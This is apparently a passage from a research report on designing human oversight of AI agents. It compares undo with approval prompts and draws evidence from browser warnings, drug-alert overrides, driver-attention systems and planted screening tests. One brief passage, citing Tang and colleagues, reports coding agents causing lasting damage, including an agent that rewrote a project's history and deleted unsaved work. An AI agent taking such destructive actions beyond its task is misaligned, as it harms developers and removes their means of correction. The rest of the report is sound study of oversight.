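Salon (2000) had already reported a similar argument by Raskin's father, Jef. In *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine*, Platt claimed never to have seen a confirmation box save anyone. A designer writing for UXmatters (2020) reported that some users still deleted things by mistake with a two-step delete button, even after it was refined to block accidental double taps. These accounts draw on professional experience, not experiments. Platt's claim is clearly too strong for AI agents, since some of Anthropic's testers did stop the dangerous command.

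Undo can still be the better choice when an approval request would catch some mistakes. Keep *p*, *q*, *L* and *c* from the rule for approval requests (the chance of harm, the catch rate, the loss and the cost of asking). Let *k* be the chance that the user notices the harm later and can still reverse it, and *u* the cost of doing so. The expected costs are then:

- with an approval request: *p*(1 − *q*)*L* + *c*
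- with undo: *p*[(1 − *k*)*L* + *ku*].

The table uses the earlier figures (one harmful action in a thousand, a 14% catch rate and $0.33 per request) and an assumed cost of $5 to reverse an action.

| Harmful action | Approval request | Undo |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 loss, reversed half the time | $1.19 | $0.50 |
| $100,000 loss, reversed half the time | $86.33 | $50.00 |
| $100,000 loss, never reversed | $86.33 | $100.00 |

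Undo is better than a request for approval, even for very serious mistakes, if users can reverse them often enough. It takes none of the user's time when the action was harmless, and it lets the user judge a result instead of a proposal. But it doesn't make users more watchful. Raskin hoped people could close their work "with reckless abandon", which is sensible only if the undo works.

Whether it works depends on *k*, which is close to zero for some agent actions, such as sending an email. One reader of A List Apart proposed delaying messages so that senders could change their minds, and another replied that this would infuriate people who use email for urgent business. A delay also helps only users who are paying attention. If an agent sends the report to the wrong address while the user is at lunch, a 30-second delay will run out before the user returns.

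An undo button on the user's own computer also can't reverse a payment or a data leak, because both put something under another person's control. A user who pays the wrong person may need that person or a bank to cooperate to get the money back. After a leak, the user can replace a password but can't make a stranger forget a client's medical history.

Undo is harder to design for shared files. Another reader described accidentally deleting other people's text in a shared editor, and asked what undo should do if somebody had already typed where the text had been. Agents raise this problem on a larger scale when they use checkpoints, which are saved copies of a project that the user can restore. If an agent spends an hour reorganising a shared folder and the user then restores the checkpoint, colleagues may also lose an hour of their work. Keeping every deleted file also creates a privacy problem,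 because people sometimes delete things so that no copy remains.

The 11 cases of lasting damage that Tang and colleagues found fit this pattern. Five affected systems outside the project, and four affected the state of the project as a whole, beyond the code the agent was working on. In one case, an agent rewrote the project's saved history and deleted work that the developer had not yet saved to it. Developers use that history to undo mistakes, so checkpoints need to be stored where the agent can't change them.

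People can't undo damage they don't know about. Raskin deleted the wrong events in Google Calendar, which had no undo at the time, and then couldn't tell which were missing. Similarly, a user whose agent deletes the only signed contract from a folder may not notice that it's gone. If deleted files can be restored for 30 days and the client asks for the contract after six weeks, it's too late to recover it. A list of deleted files would give the user a chance to notice in time, but only if they read it.

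## Field records of security warnings and medical alerts

Researchers can use records from web browsers and hospital prescribing systems to study whether people keep reading such messages over time. Both systems have shown warnings for years, and their logs record what people did when their own computers or patients were at risk. Both use risk-based gates. A browser stops before opening a suspicious website and lets the user turn back or continue. A prescribing system stops a doctor who orders two drugs that may interact dangerously, but usually lets the doctor override the alert by placing the order anyway.

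These records are better evidence of how people respond to wording, repetition and severity than of whether they can spot a bad step in an AI agent's unfamiliar work. Someone who sees a browser warning has just chosen to visit the site, and a doctor who sees a drug alert has just chosen the drug, so both know what they were trying to do. An agent chooses its own actions, often while nobody is watching. Doctors have also trained for years to judge the kind of question a drug alert raises. People can usually leave a website without losing much, but refusing an agent's request may stop a job they want done.

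### What people do at a browser warning

Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, tested the belief of many security researchers that users click through any warning. They counted responses to 25,405,944 full-page warnings, most of them from May and June 2013, using data from Chrome and Firefox users who had agreed to share it. Malware warnings appear for sites that may infect the computer, and phishing warnings for sites that try to trick people, for example into giving away a password. SSL warnings appear when the browser can't confirm a site's identity. Someone may be intercepting the connection, but often the owner has set up the site badly.

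| Share of warnings that users clicked through | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

For five of the six warnings, most users turned back. Nearly all malware and phishing warnings are correct, so a user who turned back at one had almost certainly avoided a real danger. By that measure, users avoided 77% to 93% of these threats, whereas the testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands. One likely reason is that users who see a malware warning only have to believe that the site is dangerous, while users who see an ordinary approval request have to work out for themselves whether the command is.

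Chrome's SSL warning is the exception. Users continued past it 70.2% of the time, but that doesn't prove they were careless. The logs don't distinguish intercepted connections from badly configured sites, so Akhawe and Felt couldn't tell how many people were right to continue. The Firefox figure for SSL warnings is less certain than the others because it comes from only 10,976 warnings, shown to people testing early versions of the browser.

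People took more care in real use than in laboratories. According to Akhawe and Felt, two earlier studies found that between 55% and 80% of participants clicked through a slightly older version of Firefox's SSL warning. In one of these studies, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them, because they felt safe or wanted to finish the task. In a 2007 study of bank logins, 53% of all participants clicked through an SSL warning, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. This is another reason to suspect that Anthropic's 13.6% is too low for people working on their own machines.

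Chrome's users clicked through SSL warnings about twice as often as Firefox's. Akhawe and Felt doubt that this is because bypassing the warning took three clicks in Firefox and only one in Chrome. Malware and phishing warnings required an extra click in Chrome, and its users still bypassed them more often than Firefox's did. About 85% of Firefox users who reached the last of the three clicks on an SSL warning went ahead. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once, when they see the warning, and that further clicks don't make them reconsider. They didn't design the study to test this explanation, but it is a reason to doubt that a second "Are you sure?" box makes an approval request safer.

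The browsers also produced different figures for the same behaviour. Firefox by default remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome asked again at every visit. If a user turns back from one site and visits another nine times despite the warning, Firefox shows two warnings and records a clickthrough rate of 50%, while Chrome shows ten and records 90%. Chrome also did not let users bypass the warning on some important sites, such as PayPal, so its figures leave out cases in which people would probably have been most careful. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could explain up to 15 percentage points of the 37-point gap between the browsers.

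Technical skill didn't reliably protect people. Linux users clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, although Linux offers no extra protection against phishing. Akhawe and Felt suggest that skilled users may feel more confident in their computers' security, or find warnings patronising. Windows users, though, were the most likely to bypass Chrome's malware warning. Still, a company that makes a coding agent shouldn't assume that its users' expertise will make them read requests carefully.

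### A redesign that steered people without informing them

Google later redesigned Chrome's SSL warning to help people understand the danger and make more of them turn back. The designers shortened the text and removed technical terms. They also made the "Back to safety" button stand out and, as SecurityWeek reported, hid the link for continuing in a section marked "Advanced".

In slides about the work, Felt reports that people turned back at 30.9% of the old warnings, 32.1% of those with a second design and 58.3% of those with the new one. Felt concluded that "opinionated design works where text fails", where "opinionated" means that the layout pushes people towards the recommended choice. Outside the experiment, the share of warnings at which people turned back rose from 37% to 62%, according to SecurityWeek, but people understood the new warning little better than the old one. The abstract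 of a later survey of more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users, on Google Research's *Adrienne Porter Felt* page, still lists comprehension among the problems left to solve.

The redesign therefore changed what people did without making them much better judges of the danger. That is a good result for a browser, because Akhawe and Felt wanted users to turn back at every SSL warning. But encouraging people to refuse makes sense only where nearly every request should be refused, and most of an AI agent's requests are harmless and should be approved. If a similar design made people 27 percentage points more likely to refuse any request, harmful or not, then among 1,000 requests with one harmful action, it would stop an average of 0.27 more harmful actions and about 270 more harmless ones.

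### Why an override is not always a mistake

Doctors override drug alerts much more often than browser users bypass malware warnings. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (2006), a review of 17 papers, found override rates between 49% and 96%. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found almost the same range, from 46.2% to 96.2%.

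A doctor can have good reasons to override a drug interaction alert. The patient may have taken the two drugs together before without trouble, or the doctor may plan extra blood tests or judge that the benefit outweighs the risk. The alert may also be based on an outdated list of the patient's medicines. An override rate, like an approval rate, therefore doesn't distinguish sound decisions from careless ones.

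Researchers check overrides against patients' records to judge which were justified. A team that usually includes doctors and pharmacists draws up criteria from published guidelines, and reviewers apply them to each case. Poly and colleagues report that reviewers in the same study agreed closely, with kappas of 0.79 to 0.97, but the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% in one study to 100% in another. For drug interactions, two studies of alerts from 2009 to 2011 found shares of 68.2% and 12%. Reviewers in one study share a set of criteria, so their agreement doesn't show that another team would judge the same overrides appropriate.

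In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) studied primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. Doctors and other prescribers there had overridden 60.2% of 24,849 alerts about drug interactions likely to cause serious injury. The researchers reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, 496 in all, and judged 68.2% of them appropriate and the rest inappropriate. If those shares held for every override, prescribers would have been wrong to override about 19% of all the alerts. The true figure could be lower, because the sample came from the prescribers who overrode alerts most often.

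The panel of experts judged mainly by the pair of drugs, so "inappropriate" also doesn't mean that a patient came to harm. For example, the panel classed sildenafil with tamsulosin as inappropriate because the combination can cause a marked fall in blood pressure, but it did not check whether the patients' blood pressure had fallen.

Prescribers had to select a reason before they could override an alert, but the reasons were poor evidence of what they did next. In 121 of the appropriate overrides, the prescriber had chosen "will monitor as recommended", but the records showed the monitoring in only 43 (35.5%). In 16.1% of all overrides, the prescriber chose "other" and wrote nothing. Designers who add a compulsory reason to an approval request may learn little more than which answer lets users dismiss it fastest.

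Logs can miss useful responses too. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* notes that a doctor may override an alert and act on it later, by stopping one of the drugs or ordering a heart test. This may help explain why 88.4% of the people who answered its survey rated the alerts as at least moderately useful. Logs can also overcount accepted alerts. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, many doctors who had apparently accepted an alert later placed the same order again, so the researchers counted an identical order within 48 hours as an override.

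An unusual system at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan makes it easier to rule out carelessness. A doctor who wants to prescribe certain dangerous drug combinations must contact a pharmacist for a password, which changes every day. In *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015) found 1,449 alerts for these combinations in a year of logs. The number fell to 531 when they merged repeated attempts at the same order, and to 170 when they also merged later visits by the same patient.

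Doctors overrode 65.3% of those 170 alerts, even though each override required a conversation with a pharmacist. The researchers found no related incident in the patients' records for up to 28 months afterwards. That is weak evidence of safety, because a harm affecting one patient in 100 would have about a one-in-three chance of not appearing among 111 overrides. But few people would go through a conversation with a pharmacist by reflex, so these doctors probably meant to prescribe the drugs.

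### Whether repetition wears people down

"Alert fatigue" is the medical counterpart of approval fatigue, and researchers seldom define it in a way they can measure. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews. Only one defined the term measurably, and only three reported how many overrides were appropriate or inappropriate. Ray and colleagues recommend looking for a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established starting level. Without one, a high override rate could mean that doctors have grown tired of the alerts or that the alerts were poor from the start.

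The browser data hint at fatigue, with users paying less attention to warnings they see more often. In Chrome, the most common SSL problem was a certificate (a site's proof of identity) from an issuer the browser didn't trust. It caused 56% of SSL warnings, and users clicked through 81.8% of those. Expired certificates caused 17.6% of the warnings, and users clicked through 57.4% of those. Akhawe and Felt also found that users clicked through about half of the untrusted-issuer warnings within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates.

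Akhawe and Felt call this consistent with warning fatigue, but they couldn't follow individual users over time. Another possible reason expired certificates get more attention is that they surprise people whose favourite site worked normally the day before.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to separate two explanations for alert fatigue. One is overload, in which people receive too many messages to pick out the useful ones. The other is desensitization, which is essentially habituation. The data covered 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York from January 2010 to June 2013. They received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts.

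The results for reminders are better explained by overload. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. They were also 10% less likely to accept reminders for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats, meaning reminders the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. The number of patients or visits a clinician handled made no clear difference.

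Ancker and colleagues tested for desensitization by following six newly introduced reminders, and found no decline in acceptance over time. They cite an earlier study in which doctors' response rate to alerts asking them to recruit patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Familiarity may matter more for some messages than for others, and six reminders are too few to settle the question.

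If extra reminders do cause the 30% drop, there is a point after which adding more reduces the total number that clinicians accept. Let *n* be the number of reminders per visit and *a* a constant that sets the general level of acceptance. Then:

reminders accepted per visit = *n* × *a* × 0.7ⁿ.

The average number of reminders accepted per visit peaks when clinicians see about three. For example, if clinicians accept 20% of reminders when they see three per visit, they accept 0.60 per visit on average. With four, the acceptance rate falls to 14% and the average to 0.56. The median clinician in the study received 3.2 per visit, which is close to the peak. Turan's model of a tiring reviewer predicts a similar reversal, but Turan assumed that attention falls, whereas this estimate comes from clinicians at work.

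It is only an estimate, because the study compared different clinicians rather than varying the number of reminders each one received. Clinicians who receive many reminders may have patients with more urgent problems. In the same analysis, clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which overload alone doesn't explain. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, too few to show much about what influenced their decisions.

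The evidence against repeated alerts is stronger. *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* found that clinicians had 97% lower odds of accepting an interaction alert if the patient had already received the drug. If clinicians accepted 20% of alerts about drugs new to the patient, they would accept fewer than 1% of alerts about drugs the patient had taken before. This may reflect good judgement more than fatigue, since the clinician already has some evidence of how the patient responds to the drug.

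Either way, repeating the alert achieves little. Nasuhara and colleagues suggest temporarily switching off an alert after a doctor has overridden it for a particular patient and pair of drugs. An AI agent could similarly remember that a user has approved one type of action in one folder. This is risky because the facts may change afterwards. A combination that a patient tolerated last year may be dangerous if the patient's kidneys are now failing, and a folder that held only duplicates when the user gave approval may later hold signed contracts.

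### Sorting alerts by severity

Prescribing systems can also reserve the strongest interruptions for the most dangerous drug interactions. The system Slight and colleagues studied had three levels of alert. If an interaction was life-threatening, the prescriber had to discontinue the interacting drug before continuing. If it was likely to cause serious injury, the prescriber could override the alert by choosing a reason. Alerts about less serious interactions appeared without interrupting the prescriber.

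Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, compared two academic medical centres that used the same service to detect interactions, though only one sorted its alerts by severity. The researchers reviewed 71,350 alerts from a year of records.

| Share of alerts that prescribers complied with | Sorted by severity | Not sorted |
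|---|---|---|
| All alerts | 29% | 10% |
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |

The centre that sorted its alerts used hard stops, which prescribers could not override, for the most severe ones. The 100% therefore shows only that the software worked, not that prescribers agreed with the alerts or that every order they gave up was a mistake. The moderately severe alerts are better evidence. Compliance with them was nearly three times as high at the centre that sorted its alerts, perhaps because prescribers there had learned that an interruption usually mattered. But the two centres may also have differed in their staff, their patients or the look of their alerts, so sorting may not explain the whole difference.

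Sorting alerts doesn't guarantee compliance either. Slight and colleagues studied prescribers who used a system that sorted alerts and that its owners had adjusted to reduce false alarms. These prescribers still overrode 60.2% of the alerts about serious injury.

### A stop that delayed treatment

If doctors always comply with a hard stop, some patients may lose a treatment their doctor was right to order. A randomized trial at two Philadelphia hospitals looked for this effect. Such trials are uncommon; only 13 of the 69 studies in the systematic review *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* were randomized, and the rest compared prescribing before and after a change.

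Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe the trial, which they ran with colleagues, in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*. Patients who take both warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. Under the hospitals' existing practice, a pharmacist phoned any clinician who ordered the two drugs together. From August 2006, the researchers randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians, nearly all of them resident physicians, either to this practice or to a new alert that blocked the order.

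Clinicians saw a message that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. Penn Medicine, the university health system that runs the hospitals, calls the alert a "nearly hard stop" because clinicians could get past it only by a deliberately inconvenient method. They could call the pharmacy, or enter that the patient needed the antibiotic to prevent a particular type of pneumonia. They gave that reason for only seven alerts.

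The researchers counted a response as successful if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) and, in the control group, after 20 of the 148 orders (13.5%) that would have triggered an alert.

Strom and Schinnar write that clinicians with the alert were 88% less likely to reorder, but that figure describes a fall in the odds:

odds of reordering = number who reordered / number who did not.

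Clinicians reordered in 42.8% of cases with the alert and 86.5% without it, a reduction of about half. The odds of reordering were 0.75 (83/111) with the alert and 6.4 (128/20) without it. This is a large effect for a message on a screen. It weakened steadily after the first three months, but the groups continued to differ until the end of the trial.

The measure may even have missed some successes. HealthExec's *AIM Feature* reports that warfarin was the drug clinicians reordered in 78 of the 83 cases. The alert told clinicians that a warfarin order would go through if they discontinued the antibiotic first. Anyone who did this and reordered warfarin within ten minutes followed the instructions but may have been counted as a failure.

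The researchers also checked every month for patients who had missed treatment because of the alert, and found four in all. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not receive it preventively. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. The university's ethics board considered this serious enough to end the trial in February 2007, about six months into its planned seven. The board had at first questioned whether it was ethical to deny the alert to the control group, because it was so sure the alert would work.

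A review of the four patients' records found no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused. The measured harm was therefore a loss of needed treatment, which put the patients at risk but did not visibly injure them. This is still the clearest measurement of the harm a gate can do when it blocks a correct decision.

If clinicians with the alert had behaved like the control group, about 26 of their 194 responses would have been successful instead of 111. The alert therefore produced about 85 extra successes and four treatment problems, or one problem for every 21 extra successes. It was worth having only if avoiding the drug combination 21 times prevented more harm than one missed or delayed treatment caused. Strom and Schinnar could not say whether it did, because nobody had reviewed the records of patients who received both drugs to see how many had bled. The 194 alerts concerned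 only 52 patients, so if the four problems affected four different people, about one patient in 13 had a problem.

Clinicians could have called the pharmacy at any time to get past the gate, but having that option did not ensure that patients got their drugs. An AI agent's approval gate can cause similar harm, for example if an urgent security update waits all weekend for a user who is away. To find such cases, a company would have to follow up on the actions its gate stopped or delayed as well as the ones users approved.

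## Reminders at intervals for drivers, screeners and chatbot users

A periodic prompt appears because time has passed, unlike a browser warning or a drug alert, which responds to something the user has just done. It is usually meant to help people watch for something that rarely happens. Psychologists began to study this task when the Royal Air Force worried about radar operators on long watches.

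In Norman Mackworth's clock experiments, published in 1948, people watched a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps and had to press a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. They noticed about 84% of the double jumps in the first half hour and 74% in the second. The rate fell only slightly over the rest of the two-hour session, to about 72%.

Mackworth also found that a telephone call partway through the session restored people's performance for a time, and that telling them whether they had caught or missed each signal largely kept it from falling. Feedback therefore seems to help for longer than an interruption does.

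People often miss rare targets even when they haven't been watching for long. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the pictures contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports a wider gap in a baggage-screening game. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rare items may also have been harder to recognise.

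Signal detection theory offers an explanation that doesn't require laziness. Let *p* be the chance that a picture contains a target. A searcher who wants to keep the total cost of mistakes low should report a target only when the evidence is stronger than this threshold:

threshold = [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

The threshold is how many times likelier the evidence must be if a target is present than if it is absent. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the threshold is 1 when half the pictures contain a target, 99 when one in a hundred does, and 999 when one in a thousand does. It comes down only if misses are much worse than false alarms and the searcher acts accordingly.

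Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people could avoid many of these misses when they were able to correct their last response, which suggests that they had answered too quickly. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that people searching simulated X-rays of luggage missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves. A few seconds to take back an approval would probably help AI users in the same limited way, because they could undo an accidental click but would still miss a dangerous command they had failed to recognise.

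### Asking for a sign of life

Railways have long required drivers to show that they are conscious. The simplest device is a pedal that stops the train when the driver's foot comes off it. In 2003 a train derailed near Waterfall, south of Sydney, and seven people died. The driver had probably had a heart attack at the controls, and the inquiry found that the weight of the driver's legs could have held the pedal down.

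Vigilance devices require a repeated movement, so they are harder to satisfy by accident. The German version, Sifa, requires the driver to briefly release a pedal or button at least every 30 seconds. Otherwise a light comes on, then a buzzer sounds, and then the train brakes. This protects passengers if the driver collapses, but it does less if the driver is daydreaming, because people can learn to make the movement without thinking.

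Even a prompt that does restore attention helps only for a while. Suppose a prompt comes every *T* minutes and makes the user alert for the next *r* minutes. If the user catches a share *q*₁ of harmful actions when alert and *q*₀ the rest of the time, then on average

catch rate = *q*₀ + (*q*₁ − *q*₀) × *r*/*T*.

If an alert user catches 50% of harmful actions and an inattentive one catches 14%, a prompt every 20 minutes that keeps the user alert for five minutes raises the catch rate from 14% to 23%. If users get used to the prompt and it keeps them alert for only two minutes, the rate is about 18%. More frequent prompts make up for this only if they don't shorten the effect further.

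Cars with partial automation steer and control their own speed, but the driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take over. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (IIHS, 2024) describes two month-long studies by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organisation, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In one, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot.

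At the time, Autopilot monitored attention only by measuring the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. If it detected none for a short while, it showed a message and a flashing blue light. The driver could clear the message by nudging the wheel, tapping the turn-signal stalk or turning a dial. If the driver did nothing, the alerts grew stronger until the car slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

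Over about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, roughly one every three miles. About half came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough. Drivers usually responded within about three seconds and let the alerts escalate only 72 times. Sixteen of those escalations ended in a lockout, 12 of them for the same person.

| Change from the first week to the fourth | |
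|---|---|
| First reminders per 1,000 miles | up 26% |
| Escalated alerts | down 64% |
| Time spent disengaged around the alerts | up |
| Time before hands came off the wheel again | down |

By the fourth week, a reminder was about 71% less likely to escalate than in the first. Drivers had learned what the system required, but cameras in the car showed that they looked away, took both hands off the wheel and did other things more often, both during the alerts and in the ten seconds before and after them. A company that saw only its own alert logs might wrongly conclude that drivers had become more attentive. The faster return to hands-free driving also suggests that *r* was shrinking.

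IIHS points out that the effect on safety is hard to measure. The drivers' individual lapses may have become shorter, which would make each one less dangerous. But if short lapses come often enough, the moments of attention between them do little for safety. Fourteen drivers are also too few to show how drivers in general adapt.

The other study followed 29 people who drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with the system than without it. Two groups grew more distracted during the month. A third group, which had a newer version with updated attention reminders, stayed about equally distracted throughout, at more than 30% of the time. The researchers couldn't isolate the effect of the software changes because they had recruited people who drove a lot on highways for this group. In an earlier Volvo study, which IIHS describes in *Drivers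 let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, the likelihood that a driver would seem disengaged more than doubled over a month with the system.

### Autopilot before and after the recall

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for car safety, examined 956 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot had allegedly been in use (*Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024). In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 13 of those crashes were fatal.

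For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those 59. A car at 70 mph covers more than 500 feet in five seconds. In a wider set of 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% of the drivers didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact. Yet the drivers had met Tesla's criteria for engagement. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot paired a weak system for keeping drivers engaged with permissive operating capabilities.

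The investigation covered only crashes, so it can't show how many the reminders prevented. Gaps in Tesla's data also left the true crash rate uncertain. But the investigation does show that drivers could satisfy the reminders and still fail to react to something in plain view.

Tesla began a recall in December 2023. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), it covered 2,031,220 cars, about 99% of which had received the remedy by January 2026. Tesla made the reminder's text larger and moved it higher on the screen in two models. It also made monitoring stricter just after drivers switched Autopilot on and when they approached traffic controls off the highway. Drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings would lose Autopilot for a week. An optional setting let drivers turn Autopilot on with one pull of the stalk. With this setting, steering by hand would switch off the whole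 system, not just the automatic steering.

By May 2024, NHTSA doubted that the remedy was enough. Its *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists 20 crashes in cars that already had the remedy, nine of them frontal. In preliminary tests with the cabin camera covered, NHTSA's engineers found no difference in when the warnings began under the old and new software. Drivers also had to turn on the single-pull setting themselves and could turn it off while driving.

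Judging whether the remedy made crashes more or less common requires knowing how many miles people drove with and without it, as well as the count of twenty crashes. NHTSA asked Tesla for that mileage week by week. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that a member of Congress wrote to the transportation secretary in September 2026 about 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from that year. Because people chose which videos to post, the videos can't be used to estimate how often drivers fall asleep.

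Another approach is to leave the driver some of the steering. NHTSA found that Autopilot resisted drivers who tried to adjust the steering and then switched its steering off, which can discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. Competing systems paused and then resumed. In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, owners of cars that allow shared steering were 40% to 48% less likely than other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. The survey recorded only what people said they would do, but it suggests that giving drivers a small, real part in the task may work better than having them prove their attention at intervals.

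### Watching the driver's eyes

A camera can check where drivers are looking without asking them to do anything. It interrupts only when it detects a problem, which should make it less annoying than a timed reminder. In *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system*, a 2024 survey of 3,475 owners, 87% said they kept the camera system on every time or most times they drove.

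But a designer still has to decide what counts as looking at the road. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined two fatal crashes from 2024 involving Ford's hands-free system, BlueCruise. Ford's camera system treated a driver as distracted after five continuous seconds of looking away from the road, and any look back of at least 0.2 seconds restarted the count. In principle, a driver could repeatedly look away for 4.9 seconds and glance back for 0.2, spending 96% of the time looking elsewhere without an alert.

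The driver in San Antonio, Texas, came fairly close to that pattern. In the last five seconds before hitting a stationary car, the driver looked at the central display three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1 seconds, and at the road for only one second. The system rated the driver attentive, with medium to high confidence. Two alerts had sounded earlier in the last 30 seconds, but they brought the driver's eyes back to the road only briefly. Investigators calculated that the driver had looked away for 14 to 20 of those 30 seconds.

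In the Philadelphia crash, the system recorded the driver as looking through the windshield for the last five seconds. A photograph from the car's camera showed a rectangular object, probably a phone, in the driver's hand at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators recreated the position with another person and a phone, the system consistently classified looking at the phone as looking at the road. The driver was also impaired by alcohol, which Ford's system could not detect.

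Better rules can close some of these gaps. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, gives its top ratings only to cars whose systems also add up short glances away from the road. The systems must detect when a driver looks away for a total of ten seconds within any 30, and the count restarts only after the driver looks at the road for two seconds. The San Antonio driver's 14 to 20 seconds would have exceeded that limit unless a two-second look at the road had restarted the count. The systems must also detect some ways of holding a phone.

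IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* describes tests in which engineers cover the camera, hide the driver's face and put a phone-sized block of foam in the driver's hands. No car did well in every category, but at least one car did well in each category. Even a perfect gaze tracker would not show whether a driver understood what was ahead or an AI user understood a command.

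### Planting a known test

Airports can measure whether screeners notice threats by using threat image projection, software that adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. If the screener flags the picture, the software reveals that it was a test and removes it so that the screener can check the real bag. If the screener misses it, the software displays a message to tell them. The airport keeps a record of hits and misses.

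The method makes threats seem more common, which should lower screeners' threshold for reporting one. It also gives them feedback, which helped people in Mackworth's experiments. Responding correctly requires the skill the job needs, unlike nudging a steering wheel.

Laboratory work supports the idea. Wolfe and colleagues (2007), in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, found that rare targets made people less willing to report a target, rather than less able to see one. Several attempts to correct this failed, but short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback worked. Afterward, people kept a better threshold for reporting targets while targets were rare and feedback was absent. Because the practice changes people's willingness to report targets, false alarms should rise as misses fall.

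It is much harder to establish whether planted images help screeners catch real bombs, because real bombs are too rare for an airport's records to show a difference. Screeners may also learn to recognise the pictures in the software's library. Airports also rely on scheduled breaks. The EU's 2015 aviation security rules, for example, normally limit cabin-baggage screeners to 20 minutes of continuous viewing, followed by at least ten minutes off.

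Anthropic, Ghosh and colleagues, and Dissanayake and colleagues planted errors to measure how people responded, not to make them more careful. To test whether planted errors make AI users more careful, a trial would have to plant errors repeatedly over weeks, tell users each time what they had caught or missed, and compare them with users who saw no planted errors. It should also measure how many good actions each group refused.

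Approval requests suit this method well because the user makes a clear decision each time. Suppose a user sees 1,000 real requests, one of them harmful, and the system adds 20 planted ones. The user should now refuse 21 requests instead of one. If users mind missing a test as much as missing a real danger, and mind wrongly refusing a request as much as wrongly approving one, their threshold for refusing falls from 999 to about 48.

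Most of the cost comes from the extra time users spend on each request when the tests succeed in making them more careful. Suppose a user spends 20 seconds on each request instead of five, and catches 40% of harmful actions instead of 14%. At $60 an hour, the extra care costs $250 and reading the planted requests costs another $7. The tests are worthwhile if a harmful action would cost about $990 or more. These figures are invented, but they show why planting tests makes little sense for work that is easy to undo.

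Estimating one user's catch rate would take a long time. A user who catches ten of 20 planted commands might have a true catch rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Narrowing that range to ten percentage points either way takes about 100 tests, which would be spread over 5,000 real requests at the same rate of testing. By pooling results across users, a company could compare two designs of approval request much sooner.

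Planted errors are harder to use in written answers. A screener must accept or stop every bag, but a reader can copy a planted false figure into an email without clicking anything, so the system would have to reveal the error before the text could leave the program. The system would also need a verified original answer, because otherwise it might replace one error with another and then present the first as the correction. Leaving out an important fact is a more realistic test than changing a number, but it is harder to mark fairly.

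### Reminders to take a break, and that the chatbot isn't human

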